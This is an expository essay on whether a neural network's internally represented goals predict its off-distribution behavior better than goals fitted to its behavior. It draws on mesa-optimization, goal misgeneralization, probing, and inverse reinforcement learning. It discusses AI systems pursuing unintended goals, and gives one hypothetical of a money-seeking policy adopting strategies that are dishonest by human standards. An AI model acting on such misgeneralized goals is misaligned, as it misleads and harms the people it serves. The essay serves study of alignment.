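# Do goals represented inside a network predict its off-distribution behavior better than goals fitted to its behavior?

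## What it means to predict a trained network from its goal

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training process tunes until the program does well at some task. Networks that act in an environment, such as a game or a computer desktop, often behave as if they were pursuing a goal. A goal is a natural basis for predicting what such a network will do in conditions its training did not cover. An observer can infer a goal that would account for the network's actions during training, or examine its internal workings for a component that encodes a goal and steers its choices. Which method gives better predictions is partly an experimental question, but the answer also depends on what counts as a goal and as a better prediction.

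### Policy, reward and distribution shift

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does. Formally, it gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the agent takes each action *a* in each state *s*. For example, the agents in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are neural networks that receive a picture of an 8 × 8 maze and choose whether to move up, down, left or right. One object in the maze, say a red cross, is the target.

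A reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Brown and Young gave their agents +1 for reaching the target and −0.1 for every other step, so shorter routes earned more, and they ended each attempt after 200 steps. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act, then adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable, and repeats this many times (3 million steps for each target in this case). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training ends, a network's actions no longer depend on the training objective. An agent may therefore pursue something other than what earned it reward.

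The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often each one occurs. A distribution shift occurs when the agent meets situations from a different range, and its behavior there is called off-distribution, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Brown and Young produced a shift by placing two objects in each test maze, some with colors or shapes that had never belonged to a target. Every agent still does something when it faces two such objects, even though the training reward doesn't determine which one it should reach first.

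Some failures under distribution shift have nothing to do with goals. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a loss of capability. They reserve the term goal misgeneralization for a network that keeps its skills off-distribution and competently pursues an unintended goal. Knowing the agent's goal helps little in predicting its behavior in the upside-down case, since an agent that can no longer navigate will not reach any goal.

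### Fitted and represented goals

A fitted goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because pursuing it would reproduce the observed behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior, is the standard way to compute one. Hubinger and colleagues define the "behavioral objective" as the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, in which behavior is consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well there. They note that the same behavior may be consistent with several goals, and that the system need not represent any of them internally.

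The goal fitted to Brown and Young's agents, for example, is a set of scores, one for each object. The probability that an agent picks object A over object B is a logistic function of A's score minus B's. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs, so 24 scores summarize 276 observed choice frequencies. If they do so accurately, the agent behaves as though it had a consistent ranking.

Hubinger and colleagues observe, however, that a goal can be fitted to any system, even a bottle cap, since any system perfectly optimizes the objective "1 if the system takes the actions it in fact takes, 0 otherwise." That objective fits all past behavior but cannot be used to predict new behavior, because applying it to a new situation requires already knowing what the system will do. A fitted goal is useful for prediction only when it is simpler than the behavior it summarizes and implies a particular choice in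 situations where the system has not been observed.

A represented goal is a variable inside the network that encodes an outcome and on which the choice of actions depends. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a closely related definition, in which a policy has internally represented goals, and plans towards them, when it regularly chooses actions by predicting which ones would lead to outcomes it favors. Their clearest illustration is PlaNet, a 2018 agent with learned models of the current state, of how actions change that state, and of reward. At each step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines its plan towards the better sequences. An investigator can look for PlaNet's goal in the reward model, although Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that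 it is unclear which outcomes that model came to represent.

Most networks lack such labeled parts. If a single network without a built-in planner has a goal, the goal is somewhere in its parameters and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output). Ngo and colleagues call how much such networks plan in this way an important open question.

Hubinger and colleagues study a narrower class, networks that perform explicit optimization. Such a network searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, called its mesa-objective. They stress that whether a network does this depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. A heuristic policy may produce the same actions without representing an objective, by following learned rules such as "if there is a red patch to the left, move left."

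### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for a candidate goal inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers take a trained network that maps an input *x* to an output *y*, record its activations at some layer for many inputs, and label each input with the property of interest, *z*. They then train the probe to predict *z* from the activations alone and measure its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy means that *z* can be recovered from the activations at that layer.

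The calculation no longer includes the network's own output, *y*, so it doesn't check whether the network uses *z* to produce *y*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. The probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns. Belinkov describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only get right by memorizing. Non-linear probes in particular scored well on the real labels, but only slightly better than on the random ones. Other studies he reviews found that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random parameters.

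The location of a target is normally part of a network's input, so a probe may recover it from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use it to choose actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid, supplied as text, towards a goal square. Their probes recovered a coarse map that included the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is evidence that the model encodes where the goal square is, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's moves depend on that encoding.

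To test whether behavior depends on an internal component, researchers change the component or remove it (ablation) and see whether behavior changes. The results have been mixed. In one experiment that Belinkov recounts, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted from a model's activations the information that linear probes could read. They found that deleting a property that probes had read accurately did not necessarily reduce performance much.

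Later studies have found the same gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but overwriting those activations did not affect the predicted count. In the middle layers, overwriting flipped the predictions although probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features and compares the ones a probe relies on with the ones the model relies on. Ablating the features that both used flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating equally many features that only the probe used. So even when a probe reads a goal accurately, only an intervention can show that the network acts on it.

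### Networks that training data cannot tell apart

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent gets the same reward whether its goal is to reach the door or to reach something red. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, one network may go to the door and another to the red objects.

Suppose the two networks chose the same action in every training situation. Any method that uses only this record must then return the same fitted goal, and the same forecast, for both. Since they act differently in the new maze, the forecast is wrong for at least one of them. Recording more mazes with red doors does not help. The premise is strict, since real networks with equal scores may still differ in their occasional errors or hesitations, which a careful observer could use to tell them apart.

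Networks that score equally in training but behave differently on new data are common. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two parameter settings that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's built-in biases and on chance factors such as the random starting parameters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data cannot identify the network that will do best off-distribution.

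In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) counted how often networks diverge. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In training, every acceptable string was properly nested, and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Sixty-six networks accepted every one of these strings, as the counting rule would, while 28 rejected at least nine in ten.

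Inspecting their internals can in principle distinguish such networks, because two networks with the same training behavior may compute it differently. But even a correctly identified goal is not always enough to predict what a network will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) construct a medical system that picks treatments to maximize a known outcome. Two different internal models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are connected fit everything an observer could have recorded. Once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the system would choose one treatment under the first model and the alternative under the second, even though its goal is the same. Predicting behavior from a represented goal therefore also requires knowing what the network expects its actions to bring about.

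### The terms of a fair comparison

Showing that one predictor is better than another requires forecasts made before the test. Brown and Young's object scores correctly predicted the direction of 89.73% of held-out choices, which is good evidence that the agents' preferences were coherent. But the scores don't meet this requirement, because Brown and Young fitted them to the same agents' other choices in two-object mazes, so the data already included the off-distribution behavior. Forecasting an agent's choices from its training history alone is harder, and they treat it separately.

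The investigator also has to specify the competing predictor. Li and colleagues asked whether a network's internals, observed only on familiar strings, could predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They looked for an attention head (a component that sets how much the network draws on each position in the string) whose attention tracked the places where nesting breaks down. Their competing predictor used only the training settings, which were the network's depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

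They measured success as the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so 0.5 is chance. Brown and Young apply directional accuracy to their scores, which depends only on which object the agent reaches more often, so a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one. For forecasts from training history, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the predicted probabilities depart from the observed frequencies. They also count "reached neither object within 200 steps" as a separate outcome, so agents that get lost are still scored.

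The comparison also needs a record of the data each predictor was fitted on, because the choice of data can reverse the result. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for networks not used in the fitting.

| Predictor | Networks held out at random | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
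| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out networks shared their settings with networks in the fitting data, forecasts based only on the settings were more accurate than forecasts based on the networks' internals. When the settings were unfamiliar, the settings-based forecasts fell almost to chance, while the internals kept much of their predictive value. These networks classify strings and do not pursue goals, but a represented goal should likewise be compared with a strong alternative, the best goal that an observer could have fitted to the same network's training behavior. It is much easier to beat the assumption that the agent will seek whatever earned it reward.

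Whether a network represents a goal, whether its choices depend on that representation and whether knowing the goal improves a forecast are separate questions, and evidence on one is often mistaken for evidence on another. Li and colleagues found that the answers to the last two can diverge. Some of the heads that tracked nesting supported the nesting rule, and flattening the network's attention damaged it. Heads of another type predicted the rule just as well but were suppressing it, and in networks that had them the same intervention made the nesting behavior stronger. The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test of dependence run only on training data would have missed most of its effect.

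Finding a goal inside a network can also explain its behavior without improving predictions. If the mazes in Hubinger and colleagues' example had contained doors of every color, and red objects that were not doors, an observer would have inferred "reach the door" from the agent's behavior. Finding the same goal inside the network, and showing by intervention that the agent acts on it, would explain how the agent works but would not change the forecast.

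## The argument that an internal goal should predict better

A goal fitted to a network's behavior summarizes what the network has done, and that summary may stop holding when conditions change. A represented goal is part of the computation that produces the behavior, and the network still runs that computation on new inputs. Someone who knows the represented goal should therefore be better able to predict what the network will do. How well this argument holds depends on the kind of network and on what happens to its other parts when conditions change.

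### From the mesa-objective to a forecast

Hubinger and colleagues make this argument for networks that search over possible actions or plans. They call the objective that guides the search the mesa-objective, and they reason that, once training ends, it determines which goal the network's behavior appears to serve. They expect the behavior to serve the mesa-objective more robustly than the training objective under a distribution shift, because the network computes its actions directly from the mesa-objective. In their maze example, a network that searches for routes to red things should keep reaching red things after the doors change from red to blue.

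That reasoning compares the mesa-objective with the training objective. It doesn't show that the mesa-objective also predicts better than a goal fitted to behavior. Their behavioral objective assumes perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which would presumably draw on unlimited observations, including observations under the changed conditions. No internal goal could predict better than that, because the behavior in question would already have been observed. Real observers have limited data, usually from training, and several goals fit it. Finding the internal goal helps when it shows which of those goals the network uses.

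The argument also needs networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce them mainly in varied environments, and they support this with a small mathematical model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies still under consideration. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy, and that training can supply *P* bits in total. Training can spend *f*(*x*) of those bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes *x* bits of its own in whatever situation the network meets. The remaining bits go into ready-made responses, and training has to spread them over all *N* kinds of situation. Each situation then receives

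(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that makes this total largest.

The paper doesn't specify *f*, but we can illustrate its model with invented numbers, setting *P* to 10,000 and *f*(*x*) to *x*². With 20 kinds of situation, the best split gives each one 495 bits from ready-made responses and 10 from search. With 100 kinds, the split is 75 and 50, and with 200 kinds, all 100 bits come from search. Ready-made responses contribute less to each situation as training divides them among more kinds, while the same search procedure works in all of them.

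Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that rests on questionable simplifications. They add that a training process biased toward simple programs may also favor search. The list of turns through one long maze can take longer to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve any maze. Other pressures favor heuristics. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a penalty on computing time favors answers worked out in advance. They thought that for many of the models of 2019, training would generally produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. They also concede in a footnote that they assume search is enough to give a network a coherent objective, though it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

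Ngo and colleagues drop the requirement of an explicit search. Their account also covers model-free policies, which developers train without a separate model of the environment, provided that these policies implicitly represent outcomes, predictions and plans. Some of these representations appear without anyone designing them in. Ngo and colleagues cite agents that learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product of learning to drive in a simple car-racing environment.

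They also explain why such goals should carry over to new conditions. They expect that a policy that generalizes far beyond its training does so because it has learned robust high-level representations, and they think goals built from those representations will likely generalize coherently too. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English, which also followed instructions in French. They take this as a sign that the model learned some representation of obedience that holds across languages. However, this evidence is entirely behavioral. A model with many separate rules for responding to requests would also have followed the French instructions if its rules operated on the meaning of a sentence rather than its English wording.

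### Four policies in a corridor

An invented example shows how much a goal adds to a forecast and how much other internal facts add. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. In every training run a lamp stands at the right end, and the agent earns reward for reaching it. Training might produce any of four policies:

- The lamp planner works out a route to the lamp and follows it.
- The end planner works out a route to the right end of the corridor and follows it.
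- The right-stepper always steps right.
- The lamp-stepper always steps toward the lamp.

In training, all four walk right and earn the same reward. One test moves the lamp to the left end. Another keeps the lamp at the right but blocks the direct path with a barrier, leaving a side passage as a detour.

| Policy | Training | Lamp at the left end | Lamp at the right, direct path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
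| Lamp planner | Walks right | Goes left | Takes the detour |
| End planner | Walks right | Goes right | Takes the detour |
| Right-stepper | Walks right | Goes right | Gets stuck at the barrier |
| Lamp-stepper | Walks right | Goes left | Gets stuck at the barrier |

Moving the lamp shows whether the agent responds to the lamp or to the right-hand side, but not whether it plans. The lamp planner and the lamp-stepper both go left, and the end planner and the right-stepper both go right. Blocking the path separates the planners from the steppers but doesn't reveal a planner's goal, because both planners take the same detour. An observer needs both results to identify the policy.

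Suppose an observer has watched the agent in training and in the test with the moved lamp, and has seen it go left. The observer would naturally fit the goal "reach the lamp" and predict that the agent will take the detour when a barrier blocks its path. That prediction is right for the lamp planner and wrong for the lamp-stepper. An investigator who had worked out how the agent chooses its steps would get both cases right, but for the lamp-stepper the useful discovery would be a rule rather than a goal. Looking inside helps because it reveals the procedure that produces the actions, which may or may not contain a goal.

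The lamp-stepper also generalizes well in the test with the moved lamp. It walks to a place it was never rewarded for reaching in training, and it does what the designer wanted without predicting or comparing any outcomes. The right-stepper walks competently to the wrong end, so an observer would probably class its behavior as goal misgeneralization even though it has no goal. It is similarly unclear whether a goal drove the agents in the video game CoinRun that ran to the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else.

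### What has to hold for the forecast to work

Even if a network does represent a goal, predicting what it will do in a new situation requires four further assumptions, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

The argument assumes that the network uses the goal to choose its own actions, but a network can represent a goal it doesn't pursue. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence from Jacob Andreas that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. A goal found in such a model may therefore belong to the author or character it is currently imitating, and might not affect the next text it writes.

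An intervention can show that a variable affects behavior without showing that the variable is a goal. If an investigator overwrites the variable that carries the lamp's position, the lamp planner and the lamp-stepper both turn around. To tell them apart, the investigator has to find out whether the network compares predicted outcomes, or watch what it does at a barrier.

Forecasting from a goal also assumes that the network's planning and its model of the world still work after the shift. If no training corridor contained a barrier, the lamp planner may have learned that a step to the right always moves it to the right. It will then plan a straight route, walk into the barrier and stay there, as the lamp-stepper does. An investigator who had correctly identified its goal would wrongly forecast a detour, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it does not plan.

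Ngo and colleagues make a related point about agents that plan with separate learned models of the environment and of reward. Improving the environment model would probably reduce failures caused by incompetence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The argument also assumes that the goal's encoding represents the same thing in the new conditions. A variable that tracks the lamp in every training corridor may actually respond to the brightest patch in view. In a corridor with the lamp at one end and a brighter, sunlit window at the other, the agent would then head for the window. An investigator who had labeled the variable "lamp" would make the same wrong prediction as an observer who had fitted the goal "reach the lamp" to the agent's behavior. Looking inside the network does not remove this ambiguity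 if the investigator has only recorded activations from training.

If the investigator can show the network pictures of windows and check whether the variable responds, a fair comparison must also let an observer put the agent in corridors with windows and watch where it goes. The investigator then has an advantage only if checking the variable takes fewer examples than checking the behavior, or examples that are easier to produce.

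Learned encodings sometimes match human concepts. Ngo and colleagues cite a study of the chess program AlphaZero, which had learned a range of human chess concepts, including king safety. They also explain why a near match may not be enough, using the example of a policy that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and that can come up with many new ways of making money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, some of those strategies will probably be honest by its standard and dishonest by ours. A more capable planner will find more such strategies, so small errors in an investigator's reading of the goal can lead to large errors in predicting behavior.

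The last assumption is that one goal dominates. Ngo and colleagues allow for policies with several goals that interact in complex ways in new situations, as people's conflicting drives do. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to reaching the lamp and weight 1 − *w* to reaching the right end of the corridor. In training it achieves both by walking right, so every value of *w* produces the same behavior. If the lamp is then moved to the left end, and both ends are equally far from the start, the agent goes left when *w* is more than one half and right when it is less. A correct list of the agent's goals is therefore not enough to predict which way it will go.

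Internal methods could in principle solve this problem. The training record contains no information about *w*, but the network's parameters must determine the choice, so an investigator could work out the weight from them. This is harder than finding the two goals, because it requires working out how the network would resolve a conflict that it never faced in training.

All four assumptions concern a network that no longer changes. *Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs Success Metrics*, a LessWrong essay, distinguishes the target states that guide an agent's actions from the success metrics that guide its learning. After deployment, an agent whose training has stopped still chooses actions but no longer learns, while an agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once. A goal read from a network that keeps learning may be out of date by the time of the behavior it is used to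 predict.

### Rules can generalize too

The corridor example suggests the main objection to giving goals a special role, which is that knowing a network's rule can give as definite a forecast as knowing its goal. A network without a goal may still behave systematically in new conditions, because a rule applies wherever its trigger occurs. The lamp-stepper's rule covers corridors of any length and lamps in any position. If the lamp stands at the left end behind a barrier, the lamp planner will go left and look for a way around, while the lamp-stepper will go left and get stuck.

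Alex Turner's essay on reinforcement learning, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), describes how training might produce rules of this kind. Turner argues that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation by strengthening the computations that led to them, and that it does not automatically make an agent want reward. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin may acquire something like a rule that triggers a grabbing routine whenever its trash detector responds near the center of its view. The rule would operate just as well in a new room, as long as the detector still worked there.

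Turner also answers the argument that training must favor agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. As in the mazes with red doors, selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always comes with it. He gives evolution as a counterexample to the general principle that selecting for something produces agents that pursue it, because evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at fitness.

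This position is narrower than denying that networks have goals. Turner expects the trash-collecting agent's learned computations to activate in a broad range of situations and steer it toward futures in which the trash is in the bin, which is close to what Ngo and colleagues mean by a goal. He also thinks that generally intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning will have several values, with reward among the weaker ones. His essay therefore counts against inferring a network's goal from its reward function and against assuming that a single goal dominates. It does not show that forecasts based on rules are as good as forecasts based on a goal.

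A note that Turner added in 2023 also limits the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more probable. He wrote that he had not yet tried to analyze what happens when developers first train a model on large amounts of text and then apply reinforcement learning. Such a model already has many concepts and patterns of reasoning when reinforcement learning begins, so reward can strengthen much more than simple reactions.

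A related dispute on AI-safety forums concerns what researchers should try to predict. The objective-focused side asks which objective a network holds internally and whether it is the right one. The generalization-focused side asks how the network will behave outside training, whatever its internal structure. On this view, a network that acts competently and harmfully on a mixture of heuristics is no less of a problem than one with a bad goal. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a post in this debate, attributes to Evan Hubinger the assumption that the most important cases of catastrophic behavior are intentional, meaning they come from misaligned objectives. The generalization-focused side relies less on that assumption.

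If goals cause more serious harm than heuristics do, finding a network's internal goal can be valuable even when that goal predicts ordinary behavior poorly, because it is relevant to the most harmful cases. But if heuristics can cause comparable harm, looking only for goals will miss some dangerous networks.

The best reason to care about goals in particular is that one goal can explain many different means. If the lamp is in a building with stairs, a locked door and an elevator, we can use "reach the lamp" to predict what a competent planner will do at each obstacle. A network that handles the same obstacles through rules needs a separate rule for each, so we can infer little about what it will do with an elevator from how it deals with stairs and locked doors. The lamp-stepper is easy to predict only because it has a single rule and fails at everything that rule does not cover.

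Yet variety in training also helps an observer who sees only behavior, for example when the mazes have doors of every color. Knowing the internal goal should improve predictions most when training has varied the means but kept the end fixed, as when an agent learns to get past every kind of obstacle to reach a lamp that is always in the same place. This training favors learning to plan, but the agent's behavior leaves open whether it is planning to reach the lamp or the place.

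### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists test animals by changing the value of an outcome while keeping the way to get it the same. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then gave them an aversion to that food. Control rats acquired an equally strong aversion to a different food, which they had received without pressing. In a later test no food arrived, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing produced. The controls pressed more than the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for. A rule such as "press when the lever is there" predicts no difference, so the rats' pressing must have depended on some representation of the food and its current value.

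In later experiments, extensively trained rats kept pressing for devalued food, which researchers interpret as a habit. But Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats kept their goal-directed control even after extensive training when the reward depended on the number of presses.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which longer training failed to produce stronger habits in people. In one of them, one group made about 2,100 key presses for snacks in a day and another made about 11,400 over three days. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups were equally sensitive to its loss of value. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) later reported that longer training on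 a phone app did produce habits.

A single animal can also show both patterns. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution. Making the rats ill after they drank it reduced their performance of the second action but not the first.

Continued pressing for devalued food may come from a strong habit or from weak goal-directed control, and de Wit and colleagues note that behavior in this test cannot separate the two. The evidence that distinct systems contribute comes from brain imaging and studies of animals with brain lesions.

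## What training behavior alone can and cannot determine

The corridor example had only a few candidate explanations for the agent's behavior, but when an observer fits a goal to real behavior, infinitely many reward functions would make the same actions optimal. Many of the differences between these functions never affect a prediction, while others have no effect in training but reverse the agent's best action when conditions change. Research on inverse reinforcement learning has distinguished these two kinds of difference fairly precisely, and has worked out what an observer can still predict when the data fit more than one goal.

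### Inferring a reward from behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount rate. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts as 0.81. The observer knows everything except the reward function, sees the agent's policy π, and assumes π is optimal, meaning no other policy would collect more discounted reward.

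Ng and Russell's answer is a whole set of rewards. If *R* lists one reward for each state, it fits π exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *P*_a is the table of transition probabilities for action *a*, *P*_π is the table for the actions that π chooses, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward that the agent collects from each state by following π. Multiplying it by *P*_π − *P*_a compares the totals from the states π leads to next with the totals from the states *a* leads to next. The inequality therefore requires that the agent never gain by taking *a* once and then returning to π.

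Observed behavior can never rule out a reward of zero in every state, because any behavior is optimal for an agent with nothing to gain (Amin and Singh, 2016, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Behavior also can't distinguish between rewards that differ only in zero point or scale. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, never changes the agent's choices, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives.

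Amin and Singh consider these ambiguities superficial. They worry more about rewards that fit the observed behavior equally well but would lead to different behavior in another environment. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, *y*, carries a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever *y* lies on a shortest route to *x*. Only a different arrangement of walls would show which is true.

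### Ambiguity that does no harm

Rewards can look very different and still lead to the same choices everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that an optimal policy stays optimal if the reward changes from *R*₁ to

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′ by taking action *a*, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is potential-based shaping.

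Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on a staircase and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the stairs then adds 9 to the reward, each step spent standing there subtracts 1, and stepping off subtracts 10. These changes favor no route over another from the same starting state, although an observer who noticed only the 9 might think that the agent likes stairs. An agent that steps on and straight off again gains 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and one that stays forever gains 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. Along any route, the added terms cancel until only −Φ of the starting state remains.

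This cancellation makes shaping harmless under any transition dynamics, but it depends on the discount rate. An agent with γ = 0.5 that received the same extra rewards could gain 9 − 1 = 8 by standing on the stairs forever.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes of reward go undetected with each kind of data. One of these, which they call *S*′-redistribution, is any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state the same under the training dynamics. If an action can lead to two outcomes, the reward for one can rise as long as the reward for the other falls enough to keep the average the same. Transitions that never happen in training don't enter the average, so their rewards can take any value.

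How much an observer can learn about an agent's reward also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*A*), where *A* measures how far the action falls short of the best one and β sets how reliably the agent avoids worse actions. An observer can therefore infer how much worse an action is from how often the agent takes it, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines its reward up to shaping and redistribution. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less about its reward because it never takes the worse actions, so its behavior doesn't show how much worse they are. While the environment stays the same, neither kind of ambiguity affects the choice of the best policy, because every reward that fits the behavior has the same optimal policies as the true one.

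### Two buttons

Redistributing reward can change the optimal behavior once the dynamics change. Suppose that in training an agent chooses between a left button that leads to outcome X and a right button that leads to outcome Y. The agent always presses left, as it would if X were worth 1 and Y were worth 0. Then someone swaps the two buttons' outcomes and tells the agent. At least three reward functions fit the training behavior, and they give different predictions of what the agent will do after the swap.

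| Reward | Left, then X (training) | Right, then Y (training) | Left, then Y (swapped) | Right, then X (swapped) | Forecast after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing left is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Reaching X is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Only reaching X by pressing left is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |

More training data cannot help, because the training buttons never produce the swapped transitions. A general preference for simple rewards doesn't clearly help either. Amin and Singh describe Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among rewards that fit. It favors a large gap between the chosen action and the alternatives, and it can add a penalty that favors sparse rewards. All three rewards have a gap of 1. The third has the fewest nonzero entries, and it implies that the agent will have no preference between the buttons.

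Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any table of values for actions in states, some other reward is indistinguishable from the true one in training but gives exactly the values in that table wherever the dynamics have changed. Even a small change is enough. For example, if the left button leads to X 90% of the time and to Y otherwise, and X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, then pressing left is worth 0.9 on average. A reward of 1.8 for pressing left and reaching X, and −7.2 for pressing left and reaching Y, has the same average. If the chance of X drops to 80%, the value of pressing left falls to 0.8 under the true reward and to 0 under the alternative.

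Few observers would propose a reward of −7.2, and a preference for simple rewards would exclude it. The first two rewards in the table are harder to exclude because both are simple. Many fitted rewards do not carry over to changed environments. *oIRL (2020)*, which proposes a method for reducing this problem, attributes it to learned rewards being generally "heavily entangled with the dynamics of the environment".

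Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics being considered. To get such a reward, they require the learned reward to depend only on the agent's state. *f-IRL* (2020) restates their proof that a reward disentangled from all possible dynamics must take this form. In the button example, this restriction rules out every reward that depends on a press. It leaves a preference for X over Y, which predicts that after the swap the agent will press right.

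The restriction amounts to assuming that the agent cares about outcomes, so it gives the wrong prediction for an agent that learned to press left. It also can't distinguish between outcomes that always occur together in training, such as reaching the lamp and reaching the right end of the corridor.

### Observers who design the environments

Amin and Singh show how much more an observer can learn by changing the environment and watching the agent again. Their observer can choose any transition dynamics for a fixed set of states and see the agent's optimal policy under each.

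The observer first finds the most rewarding state by comparing states in pairs. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, and its choices show which state it prefers. A single environment can contain many pairs, so each round eliminates half of the candidates. The same procedure finds the least rewarding state.

For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying in that state and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, the gamble is worth at least as much as the state, and the observer raises α in the next round. If it stays, the observer lowers α. The value of α at which the agent switches gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

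The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. With 100 states and an allowed error of 0.01, that number is 21: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to locate all the others.

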